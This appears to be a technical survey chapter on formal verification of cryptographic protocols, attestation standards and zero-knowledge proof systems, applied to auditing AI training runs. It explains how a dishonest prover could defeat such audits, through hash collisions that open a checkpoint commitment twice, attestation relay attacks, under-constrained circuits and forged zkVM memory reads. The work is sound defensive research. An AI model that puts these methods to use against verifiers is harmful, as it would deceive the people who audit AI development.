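The most efficient version of the attack needs chosen-prefix collisions, a hash function that preserves a collision when the same data follows both inputs, and a message format with room for meaningless bytes. Bhargavan and Leurent demonstrated it against TLS 1.2, the protocol that then protected much of the web. With MD5, impersonating a client took about 2³⁹ hash computations, or an hour on a machine with 48 processor cores, whereas finding a second preimage would have taken about 2¹²⁸ computations.

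Another of their attacks worked even when TLS used SHA-256, because TLS shortened each connection's identifier to 96 bits. By the birthday bound, finding two that match takes about 2⁴⁸ computations. They found a matching pair for an older version of TLS in 20 days on four graphics chips, and estimated that renting the computing power would cost $140 to $200.

About 31 percent of the million most popular websites supported MD5 signatures at the time. Firefox accepted them from websites even though its developers had meant to disable them. After the disclosure, several software makers turned MD5 signatures off, and the designers of TLS 1.3 removed them from the draft standard.

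Some of the other attacks needed a chosen-prefix collision in SHA-1. Bhargavan and Leurent put the work required at 2^77 computations, and seven years later Cheval and colleagues put it at 2^63.4. For IKEv2, a protocol that sets up encrypted connections between networks, the attacker could compute one collision in advance and reuse it against any number of connections.

### Four kinds of weakness

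*A Symbolic Intruder Model for Hash-Collision Attacks* (Chevalier and Kourjieh, 2006) proposed a symbolic attacker that can compute collisions. *Hash Gone Bad* (Cheval et al., 2023) covers many more hash function weaknesses and automates the search for attacks that exploit them. It sorts the weaknesses into four groups, and an attacker may have abilities from several groups at once.

| Group | What the attacker may be able to do |
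|---|---|
| Collisions | Use one fixed pair of colliding inputs; find preimages or second preimages; find collisions after one shared prefix or after two chosen prefixes; make any inputs collide |
| Length extension | Add the same data to two colliding inputs and keep the collision; compute the hash of a longer input without knowing its beginning |
| Output control | Choose a digest that looks random; choose any known message as the digest |
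| Input leak | Recover the whole input from its digest |

Some attacker abilities include others. For example, an attacker who can find a collision for any two prefixes can also find one when both prefixes are the same. A protocol that is secure against the stronger attacker is therefore secure against the weaker one, so the tool doesn't need to check both. There are 264 distinct combinations of abilities, and this shortcut settled about two thirds of the cases without running Tamarin.

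Simple weaknesses enter the tools as equations. If pre is a function that finds an input for a given digest, c and d are two fixed inputs, and leak is a function that recovers an input, then

H(pre(z)) = z

H(c) = H(d)

leak(H(z)) = z

describe an attacker who can find preimages, a single known collision, and a hash function that reveals its inputs. Cheval and colleagues tried such equations on 20 protocols. Leaving input leaks aside, they found only one potential attack, on an older protocol called TESLA. The equations are too weak for most real attacks, because they give the attacker a colliding input but no control over what it contains.

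Chosen-prefix collisions give the attacker that control, but they are much harder to model. The tool has to treat (a ‖ b) ‖ c and a ‖ (b ‖ c) as the same string. It also repeatedly has to find the values that make two terms equal, and with concatenation there can be infinitely many. For example, 0 ‖ x = x ‖ 0 holds for x = 0, 00, 000 and so on. Cheval and colleagues connected Tamarin to software that issues a warning when its list of solutions may be incomplete. Tamarin then stops, but this rarely happened. For ProVerif, they added functions that approximate how hash functions such as SHA-256 process their input.

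They also stopped describing the hash function by equations. In the new method, Tamarin records every hash computation as an event Hash(input, output) and at first lets any two inputs have the same output. A further rule then discards every run with a collision that the chosen weakness doesn't allow. For chosen-prefix collisions that survive extension, the rule is that if Hash(i, o) and Hash(j, o) both occur and i ≠ j, then

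i = p ‖ cp₁(p, q) ‖ l and j = q ‖ cp₂(p, q) ‖ l

for some p, q and l. Here p and q are the prefixes, cp₁ and cp₂ compute the strings that make them collide, and l is whatever follows.

### Old attacks and new variants

Cheval and colleagues used the new method on five protocols: SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers; IKEv2; Telegram's key exchange; the old programming interface of the photo site Flickr; and Sigma′, a simplified key exchange that Bhargavan and Leurent had used to explain their attack. The table lists the main results.

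| Protocol | Weakness the attack needs | Consequence | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma′ | Chosen-prefix collisions that survive extension | The attacker learns the session keys | No |
| Sigma′ | Chosen-prefix collisions | The same, and both sides are wrong about the other's role | Yes |
| SSH | Shared-prefix collisions that survive extension | The two sides disagree about which encryption methods they agreed on | No |
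| SSH | Second preimages that survive extension | The same | Yes |
| SSH | None, if the software drops length fields before hashing | The same | Yes |
| IKEv2 | Shared-prefix collisions that survive extension | The attacker impersonates the side that started the connection | No |
| IKEv2 | A single collision that survives extension | The two sides disagree about one minor value | Yes |
| Flickr | Length extension | The attacker forges requests | No |

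Tamarin found each of these attacks in under a minute. It rediscovered every previously reported attack of this kind on the protocols tested. None of the new variants was serious enough for the team to warn software makers.

The SSH attack that needs no weakness in the hash function uses the ambiguity described earlier, in which different values give the same string when joined. The attack isn't practical against SSH, but an early version of the European Union's gateway for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps had the same flaw. The gateway's operator could have altered a country's data, or a country could have denied uploading it. The developers fixed it before the system went into use.

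The results also show which hash weaknesses don't lead to an attack on a given protocol. Tamarin found no attack on Telegram's key exchange even when the attacker could find preimages and chosen-prefix collisions, extend hashes, and recover their original inputs. It found one only when the attacker could influence the digests. Designers could use such results to decide which protocols most urgently need a new hash function.

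But such results depend on how the protocol is modeled. The automatically generated summary lists attacks on Sigma′ only if colliding inputs still collide after the same suffix is added to both, while the new attack doesn't need this property. The two results probably come from slightly different models of which parties may communicate with each other. A designer who read only the summary would think Sigma′ safer than it is. The team confirmed with its tool that adding each side's role to the signed data prevents the new attack.

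Hernández-Sánchez and Escobar (2025), in *Hash Functions Vulnerabilities*, modelled many of the same weaknesses in Maude-NPA, a tool that searches backwards from a bad outcome for a way to reach it. Maude-NPA also handles algebraic operations that many other tools leave out. It rediscovered the known attacks on Sigma′, but finding the main one took 5.5 days with equations and 6.7 hours with a method closer to the event-based one.

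It also found a new attack on a protocol by Catherine Meadows and colleagues that times a device's replies to check whether it is nearby. One version uses preimages and took five minutes to find. The other uses second preimages with leaked inputs and took 37 minutes.

### A worked example: committing to a checkpoint

The same method works for a small part of a training-verification protocol. Suppose a verifier wants a commitment to a checkpoint with weights w:

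1. The verifier sends a fresh random number n.
2. The prover picks a random string r and replies with c = H(n ‖ r ‖ w) and its signature on c. The verifier stores n and c.

Later the prover opens the commitment by sending r and w. The verifier recomputes the hash, and if it matches c, records the event Opened(c, w). It may ask for several openings, perhaps one for a replay and another for an inspection. The property "one commitment, one opening" is then:

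if Opened(c, w) and Opened(c, w′) both occur, then w = w′.

The prover may be dishonest, so the attacker gets its signing key.

With a perfect hash, the property holds. The verifier records both events only if H(n ‖ r ‖ w) = H(n′ ‖ r′ ‖ w′) = c. No equation involves H, so the two inputs must be the same string. If the random numbers and strings have fixed lengths, the weights start at the same place in both inputs, so w = w′. If r could have any length, a dishonest prover could move the last part of r to the beginning of w, and the property would fail without any collision, as in the SSH example.

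Now add the rule for chosen-prefix collisions,

H(p ‖ cp₁(p, q)) = H(q ‖ cp₂(p, q))

and let a be the weights from the declared run and b the weights from an undeclared one. The property then fails, as this trace shows:

1. The verifier sends n.
2. The prover picks r and sets p = n ‖ r ‖ a and q = n ‖ r ‖ b. The collision functions give it s = cp₁(p, q) and t = cp₂(p, q).
3. It sends c = H(n ‖ r ‖ a ‖ s) with a valid signature, and the verifier stores n and c.
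4. It opens c with r and a ‖ s. The hash matches, so the verifier records Opened(c, a ‖ s).
5. It opens c again with r and b ‖ t. By the new rule this hash also matches, so the verifier records Opened(c, b ‖ t).

The verifier's random number stops the prover from preparing the collision in advance, but it does not prevent the attack. A deadline might therefore help in practice, since a prover that needs an hour to find a collision cannot reply within a minute. In the symbolic model, cp₁ and cp₂ take no time, so the trace would be the same with any deadline.

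Results for other weaknesses need more interpretation. If only one fixed pair of inputs collides, the property holds, because neither input begins with n. Collisions after a shared prefix break the property, but both openings contain the same weights a and differ only in meaningless bytes. This is harmless unless the file format lets those bytes change how software reads the rest of the file.

The result for second preimages is more misleading. Cheval and colleagues model a second preimage as a term with no internal structure, so it doesn't begin with n, the verifier rejects it, and the property holds. But a real attacker who could find second preimages could probably find one that begins with n, so this result would give the verifier false confidence.

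### Formal analyses of attestation

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard that lets hardware components prove their identity and firmware to each other. It is meant to support confidential computing on Intel's TDX processors and Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100. It became an international standard in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

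Cremers, Dax and Naska made the first formal models of SPDM 1.2 in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. The protocol was too complex to analyse in one piece, so they split it into four models and used Tamarin to prove the main security properties of each. They later modelled the whole protocol in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024) and used Tamarin to find a critical attack.

SPDM devices can authenticate each other in several ways, including with certificates or a secret key they already share. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode, which doesn't always require it to identify itself, and ends it with the last message of the shared-key mode. The other device checks this message with keys it has just agreed on with the attacker, and wrongly concludes that the attacker knows the shared key. The attack also worked on the official reference software, and the standard's developers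 rated its severity 9.0 out of 10.

The fix is to check that a session ends in the mode it began in. Tamarin then proved authentication in every mode, and the main proofs took less than three hours of computation in total. Building the model took three to four months, even though the team started from its earlier models.

The separate proofs were correct, but they couldn't cover an attack that combines two modes. A training audit that combines commitments, replay, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs could have similar gaps. Cremers and colleagues add that they would have missed the attack if they had described each mode as a fixed sequence of steps, as many analysts do, because the model would not have included switching between modes.

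One proven property is that the firmware measurements a verifier receives are the ones the device sent, but this doesn't show that the device measured its firmware honestly. The proofs also assume perfect cryptography, and SPDM wasn't among the protocols that Cheval and colleagues tested with weaker hash functions.

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues found a similar problem in Intel's TDX. Earlier analyses had covered only the attestation protocol. When the team also modelled how the system is initialised, it found violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy that occur even if every component Intel lists as trusted behaves correctly.

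A remote verifier also needs a secure connection to the machine that produced the attestation. Intel's RA-TLS provides one by sending attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that an attacker can divert such a connection to a different server. The evidence describes the server's configuration but no longer establishes which server the verifier has reached.

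According to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the attacker needs the attestation key of only one machine anywhere in the world. Physical attacks have already extracted such keys. In a training audit, a prover with one stolen key could make a compromised machine answer in place of the machine the verifier wanted to check.

In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the verifier's request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The attacker doesn't need a stolen attestation key, but does need access to whatever data ties the evidence to the connection. A prover could use this attack to show evidence from an honest machine while training on another.

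In a talk on this research, Sardar reported relay attacks on several proposed standards and on software already in use, including an implementation for Meta's AI. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that implementation extensively without finding the flaw, which was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Sardar suggests that checking the evidence only during connection setup may never be enough, and proposes checking it afterwards. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), another draft for the IETF, uses ProVerif to compare different ways of tying the evidence to the connection.

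### What a symbolic analysis of training verification could cover

An arXiv search found no symbolic analysis of a training-verification protocol, only work on the tools themselves and on attestation. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would be a good candidate for one. Its security depends on the order in which the verifier commits to its seed, signs the prover's record and reveals the seed, and on who holds the network tap's key. Because Tamarin allows any number of sessions, it could also cover simultaneous audits, which the team's own analysis leaves out.

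The result would still not measure the probabilities in the previous section, such as the chance that random checks miss every false step. A symbolic tool covers every possible selection of steps, including one that contains only honest steps, so it reports an attack whether the verifier checks ten steps or 1,000. If the analyst excludes that selection, the tool may prove that the verifier never accepts a false record, again regardless of how many steps the verifier checks.

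The model also ignores how much computation an attack takes. An attacker either can find collisions or cannot, so the model treats an attack that takes 2³⁹ computations the same as one that takes 2¹²⁸. Similarly, it can't represent partial leaks, so it must treat a hash function that reveals 64 bits of its input as either perfect or revealing everything.

Numerical tolerance is harder still, because equality in the symbolic model is transitive. Suppose an analyst allows for rounding with a rule that numbers are equal if they differ by at most 0.01. Then 1 equals 1.01, which equals 1.02, and after 100 steps 1 equals 2. Any two sets of weights would be equal, so every replay would succeed. The analyst can instead treat "the replay matched" as a single yes-or-no event, but must then assume that the tolerance separates rounding from cheating.

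Even for exact messages, a symbolic proof does not automatically apply to real software. Cheval and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Michael Backes, Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner showing that one general method for turning symbolic proofs into guarantees about bit strings cannot work for a real hash function modelled as a symbol without equations. The known positive results treat the hash function as a random oracle.

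## Machine-checked proofs and bug-finding for proof systems

The symbolic tools in the previous section don't give probabilities, so cryptographers use the computational model when they need them. In this model, messages are strings of bits, the attacker is any program with limited running time, and a proof bounds the attacker's chance of success. Proof assistants are programs that can check every step of such a proof. By late 2026, researchers had used them to verify sum-check, several other building blocks of zero-knowledge proofs, and many of the equations inside zkVMs. But nobody has verified a complete zkVM, and auditors keep finding serious bugs in the parts the proofs don't cover.

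### From a double opening to a collision

Security statements in the computational model usually take the form of a game, like the binding and hiding games described earlier. To prove that no attacker can win, a cryptographer often gives a reduction, a program that would use any winning attacker to solve a problem believed to be hard.

Take the Merkle tree over eight batches. The attacker outputs a root, a position and two different batches with their paths, and wins if both paths lead from that position to the root. The reduction turns this attacker into a collision finder:

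1. It runs the attacker and receives the batches B and B′.
2. It hashes both. If the digests are equal, B and B′ are a collision.
3. Otherwise it joins each digest with its neighbour from the path and hashes the result. The two inputs differ, because they contain different digests in the same place. If the outputs are equal, the inputs are a collision.
4. It repeats step 3 up to the root, where the outputs must be equal. It has therefore found a collision somewhere along the way.

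The reduction succeeds whenever the attacker does, and it computes at most eight extra hashes, or 42 for a tree with about a million batches. So if no program can find a collision with probability above b in a given time, no program can open a root twice with probability above b in slightly less time. This is the b in the error bound for a complete audit.

Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, gives the same kind of reduction for a tree used in a real prover, but it doesn't help there because collisions in the tree's hash are easy to find. To hash two digests, the software applies a permutation to them and keeps only part of the output. Anyone can run the permutation backwards, so they can pick two outputs that agree in the kept part and compute the inputs that produce them. Kim therefore has to assume directly that nobody can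 open one position to two different leaves. This may well be true, because the colliding inputs look random and a cheater would still need data that hashes to them, but it is a less standard assumption than collision resistance.

### Machine-checked results so far

General proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle accept a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, can check it. In EasyCrypt, a more specialised tool, the user writes a series of games and justifies each change from one to the next. CryptoVerif searches for the series automatically, and people use it mostly for key exchange and similar protocols.

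Sum-check is the most thoroughly formalized part of a modern proof system, with soundness proofs in both Isabelle and Lean. Kim lists several Lean projects that extend such proofs to GKR. The basic theorems cover an interactive verifier that draws truly random challenges, so they need no assumption about a hash function.

The broadest library is Verified-zkEVM's *ArkLib*, which describes proof systems in Lean as combinations of small protocols and derives the security of the whole from that of the parts. It includes sum-check, Spartan, Plonk and FRI (the low-degree test used in many hash-based systems). The library is partway through moving to a new framework, and theorems in the old framework do not automatically hold in the new one. It also contains some published results whose proofs nobody has formalised yet, but no other theorem may depend on them.

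*ArkLib* and *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) both model the Fiat–Shamir challenge hash as a random oracle. *Isabelle/STARK* extends the analysis of FRI through Merkle openings to a non-interactive proof of a fixed statement. *ArkLib* builds on VCVio, a Lean library for game-based proofs that also uses random oracles. VCVio's documentation, *Machine-Checked Cryptographic Proofs in Lean*, lists proofs that a random-oracle commitment is binding and hiding, as well as a bound for SLH-DSA, a US standard for signatures that rely only on hashes. For one version of SLH-DSA, an attacker whose hash computations and signing requests add up to q forges a signature with probability at most q/2¹²⁷, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ when q = 2⁸⁰.

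*VCVio* (Tuma, Dao and colleagues, 2026) also proves the forking lemma, a standard tool for showing that whoever produces a Fiat–Shamir proof knows the witness. One runs the prover twice with the same first message but different answers from the oracle, then computes the witness from the two results. A recent EasyCrypt version assumed as an axiom that the prover can be rewound in this way, but the Lean version does not need that axiom.

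Checking a proof by machine does not make the random oracle assumption more realistic. The 2025 attack on the GKR-based system does not contradict any of these theorems, because the random oracle model does not cover that attack.

The exact wording of a theorem matters too. Isabelle checks Kim's proof that the protocol rarely accepts a claim for which no valid path exists. But a path contains many more numbers than a root, so a valid path probably exists for almost any leaf and root, even if nobody could find it. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing. Ordinary soundness has the same problem with a perfectly hiding commitment. The useful version of the theorem is about the specific path the prover sent, and Kim proves it only on paper.

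AI systems drafted Kim's paper and wrote the Isabelle code under Kim's direction. This way of working is becoming common. For example, a researcher at zkSecurity formalised the soundness of FRI in about six weeks of part-time work with AI agents. Because the proof assistant's kernel checks each proof, it is fairly safe to let an AI write them. But the kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one readers need, so a person still has to read the theorem statements.

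### Under-constrained circuits

Even a perfect proof system proves only that the prover knows values that satisfy the circuit's equations. A circuit is under-constrained if its equations accept values that the intended computation would never produce.

Neural networks in fixed-point arithmetic have to divide by the scale after a multiplication. Suppose a circuit that works modulo 97 divides v by 10 and rounds down. The prover supplies the quotient q and the remainder r, and the circuit checks that

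v = 10q + r

For v = 23, an honest prover supplies q = 2 and r = 3. But q = 5 and r = 70 also pass, because 10 × 5 + 70 = 120, which leaves remainder 23 when divided by 97. Checking that r lies between 0 and 9 rules out this answer but still allows q = 50 and r = 8, because 508 also leaves remainder 23. The circuit must also check that q lies between 0 and 8, which keeps 10q + r below 97, so only the honest answer passes.

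If the check on q were missing from a training proof, a developer could replace 2 with 50 in the middle of a calculation and still prove the step. Ordinary tests would not reveal the missing check, just as they would not reveal values missing from the challenge hash.

### Tools that look for missing constraints

Picus, a tool offered by the security firm Veridise, checks whether two sets of values can satisfy a circuit's equations with the same input but different outputs. For the circuit that checks only r, it could return the quotients 2 and 50. Picus relies partly on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

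A circuit can give exactly one output for every input and still be wrong, for example if it rounds up where the training rule rounds down. To exclude such errors, someone has to write down what the circuit should compute. With refinement types, the programmer attaches a condition to a value, such as "q is v divided by 10, rounded down", and the type checker accepts the circuit only if the equations imply the condition. With Clean, a language embedded in the proof assistant Lean, programmers both write the circuit and prove it correct in Lean.

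Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, tested six automatic tools on 70 real bugs in Circom, a popular language for writing circuits. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, at least one tool found the bug in 45.7 percent of cases. On the 56 full projects that still compiled, the share fell to 19.6 percent, with many errors and timeouts. The tools found all six bugs in isolated code where a programmer had computed a value without constraining it, but none of the six flaws in a circuit's overall design.

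AI agents already do much better at finding bugs. The circom-auditor instructions for AI coding agents were announced in August 2026 alongside zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*. Agents using them found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits and up to 40 of 56 in full projects. Because these bugs were public, the models may have seen some in training, so the figures could overstate how well the agents find new ones.

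Agents and automatic tools also differ in what a clean result means. If Picus verifies a circuit, no second output exists for the same input under its modelling assumptions, whereas an agent that finds no bug may have missed one.

### Removing checks from machine-learning circuits

Extra checks make a circuit safer but slower to prove. Frameworks that turn neural networks into circuits add many of them, because they build each operation from a template that has to work in any context. For example, if one layer checks that a number is at most 1,000 and the next checks that the same number is at most 500, the first check is redundant.

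Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, remove a check only if the remaining constraints imply it. The smaller circuit then accepts exactly the same values as the original. Testing the checks one at a time is not enough. Suppose a circuit requires

x + y = 10, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

Each range check follows from the equation and the other check. If the designer removes both, the prover can use x = 50 and y = 57, which sum to 10 modulo 97. The tool therefore records which constraints it used to derive each fact, and rejects a removal if its justification is circular.

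On circuits for several types of network, with up to 25.3 million constraints, the tool removed 25.5 percent of the constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4 percent. The largest reductions were 48.7 percent in constraints and 72.8 percent in proving time. Earlier optimisers removed at most 0.4 percent of the constraints from the same circuits.

These circuits prove a model's outputs, but training circuits built from similar templates would probably contain similar redundancy. The guarantee is only relative to the original circuit, so if the framework omitted a necessary check, the smaller circuit lacks it too.

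### Bugs in current zkVMs

A zkVM replaces handwritten circuits for each program with one set of circuits for a processor's instructions. This saves work, but one mistake can then affect every program. Recent soundness bugs, all since fixed, were in quite different parts of the software:

| zkVM | What a dishonest prover could do | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | Make the verifier accept any value for a memory read | Arguzz, a fuzzer, in 2025 |
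| Airbender | Forge the results of branches and comparisons | Veridise's tool-based review, early 2026 |
| SP1 | Commit to tables of one shape and prove facts about another | A bug-bounty participant, published April 2026 |
| OpenVM | Forge an equation between elliptic-curve pairings | zkSecurity's AI auditor, published July 2026 |

The RISC Zero bug matters most here because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use RISC Zero as the reference for their training proofs. A zkVM must prove that each read from memory returns the value last written there, which RISC Zero does by matching long lists of memory operations. In version 2.0.0, a dishonest prover could forge the result of a read by adding entries that cancelled each other out. Version 3.0.5 fixed this. In the training design, the checking program reads the prover's intermediate values from memory, so a prover that could forge reads could probably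 get a proof accepted for a step that never happened. The term z in the error bound would then be close to 1.

Arguzz found the RISC Zero bug by fault injection. It changes one value while the prover runs and gives the resulting proof to an unmodified verifier, which should reject it. zkSecurity's zkvmBlast uses the same method and reproduced the bug as a test.

zkvmBlast also runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and looks for disagreements. It found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which let a prover forge anything. For example, RISC-V, the instruction set these zkVMs follow, has a register that always holds 0, and a program may legally write to it without effect. SP1 and Pico could not prove a program that wrote 7 + 3 there. In a training audit, such a bug could make an honest developer fail, and the verifier might mistake the failure for an attempt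 to hide something.

The SP1 flaw was in the circuit for recursive proofs. *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) reports that this circuit received the heights of the prover's tables twice, once for checking the commitment and once for evaluating the committed data, and never checked that the two sets matched. The ordinary verifier was safe because it derived both sets from the same data. Nobody showed how to use the flaw to prove an arbitrary false statement, but the advisory warns against relying on the obstacle to doing so, because it was not designed as a safeguard. Version 6.1.0 added the missing check.

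*Tooling Engagement Report* (Pailoor, Dominguez and Neal, 2026) describes using Picus on 26 components of Airbender. Picus initially verified 19, found two faulty and left five unresolved, mostly large circuits. It verified the two faulty components after they were repaired. The review also found two critical flaws outside the circuits, in the code that combines many partial proofs into one. That code did not ensure that all the partial proofs used the same challenges, which no analysis of the individual circuits could have revealed.

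### Verified circuits beside faulty code

Kolozyan and colleagues found that most verification of zkVMs proves only that any values satisfying the equations for an instruction describe a correct execution of that instruction. In October 2025, for example, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced Lean proofs of this property for the core circuits of SP1's new version. These proofs did not prevent the recursion flaw, which was in a different circuit. They also did not show that the prover can always prove a correct execution, and SP1 was later found to be unable to prove a legal jump instruction. A newer project, *sp1 clean native*, covers both properties.

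*Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) reports Lean proofs for two kinds of hash circuit, which are especially useful for opening commitments. OpenVM's proofs for ordinary instructions assume that the argument connecting its circuits is sound. That argument counts how often one circuit looks up a value in another's table. *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (zkSecurity, 2026) explains that the count is only correct modulo a prime. If the prime were 97, a prover could look up a forbidden value 97 times and the count would be 0. The system therefore has to limit the total number of lookups.

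leanMultisig, a zkVM with circuits formalised in Lean, had three bugs in the layer that generates its challenges, as Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, reported in March. One was the zero-padding error mentioned earlier, which let a prover reuse a proof for a different public input. Another disabled a protection against grinding. Before it gets certain challenges, the prover has to find a number that produces a hash ending in a set number of zero bits, which makes each attempt more expensive. At the highest setting, the verifier had to compute 2⁶⁴ − 1 with 64-bit integers. The calculation overflowed and gave 0, so the verifier checked no bits and accepted any number.

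Formalising the circuits could not have exposed these bugs, because the bugs were not in the circuits. Even a formal model of the challenge layer could have missed the overflow if it used ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

S-two, the proof system behind Starknet, is a similar case. In June 2026, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) presented a Lean proof that any values satisfying S-two's equations represent a correct computation. That same month, Axiom's AI system was able to forge an S-two proof because the challenge hash left out a value, as described earlier. The two results are compatible because the theorem applies only when there are values that satisfy the equations, and the verifier accepted the forged proof without them.

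Developers can bring a model closer to the running software in several ways. A tool can export the equations from the code, but the verifier has to trust the tool. A person can write the model by hand and test whether it matches the code. For the zkVM Jolt, researchers compared their model's tables with the real ones on every input where feasible and on random inputs elsewhere. Developers can also write the circuit in Clean from the start, which leaves no separate model but requires them to rewrite existing code.

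In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) warns that formally verified cryptographic libraries in general can give false assurance. A verifier should therefore ask which version of the software a proof covers and what the proof assumes about the parts it doesn't cover.

### A full proof for training verification

For soundness, the developer's own proving software does not have to be correct. If it makes a mistake, the verifier should simply reject the result. This greatly reduces the amount of code to verify, but several parts remain:

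| Part | What the proof must establish | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic | Which output the chip gives for each input, including rounding | Formal models of standard floating-point arithmetic exist, but chipmakers publish only part of how their matrix units round |
| Training step | What the declared layers, optimiser and data order should compute | Developers define it in ordinary PyTorch or JAX code, which would need a formal counterpart |
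| Checking program and compiler | The program performs the intended checks, and compiling it does not change them | Verified compilers exist for C and some special languages, but zkVM programs are usually in Rust |
| zkVM circuits | Only correct executions satisfy the equations | Proofs cover many instructions and a few hash circuits, but hardly any lookup and memory arguments |
| Proof system | A false statement passes only with a stated small probability | Theorems cover important components, with a random oracle for Fiat–Shamir |
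| Verifier program | The running code rejects whatever the mathematical verifier rejects | Mostly missing |
| Hardware record | The committed values came from real chips | Needs network taps, inspections or trusted chips |

The first two rows are specific to training, and errors there could make the verifier too strict or too lenient. In three-digit arithmetic, for example, a chip that adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and rounds once gets 101, while one that rounds after each addition gets 100. If the specification describes the wrong chip, the verifier rejects honest steps. If the designers then loosen the specification to accept both results, a dishonest prover can choose between them.

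Verification of the proof system and the circuits is further along than verification of the code, but the two still have to be connected. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, the best result for a verifier program is an EasyCrypt proof that the verifier of the blockchain ZKsync Era matches its specification. Nobody had proved that the specification itself was sound. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes another approach, which translates Rust code into Lean and verifies it there against specifications from *ArkLib* and a library for polynomials and finite fields.

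The last row is different because no mathematical proof can establish that a network tap is genuine or that an inspector saw every cable. A formal proof can assume an honest tap, just as it can assume that SHA-256 is collision resistant, and show what follows. The error bound for a complete audit would be a good early target, since it combines a few probabilities and VCVio already handles such arguments.

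Proofs also need maintenance because zkVMs change several times a year. Kolozyan and colleagues found that several verification projects covered code that is now obsolete. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the same version of the verifier throughout an audit and commissioning proofs and reviews of only that version.
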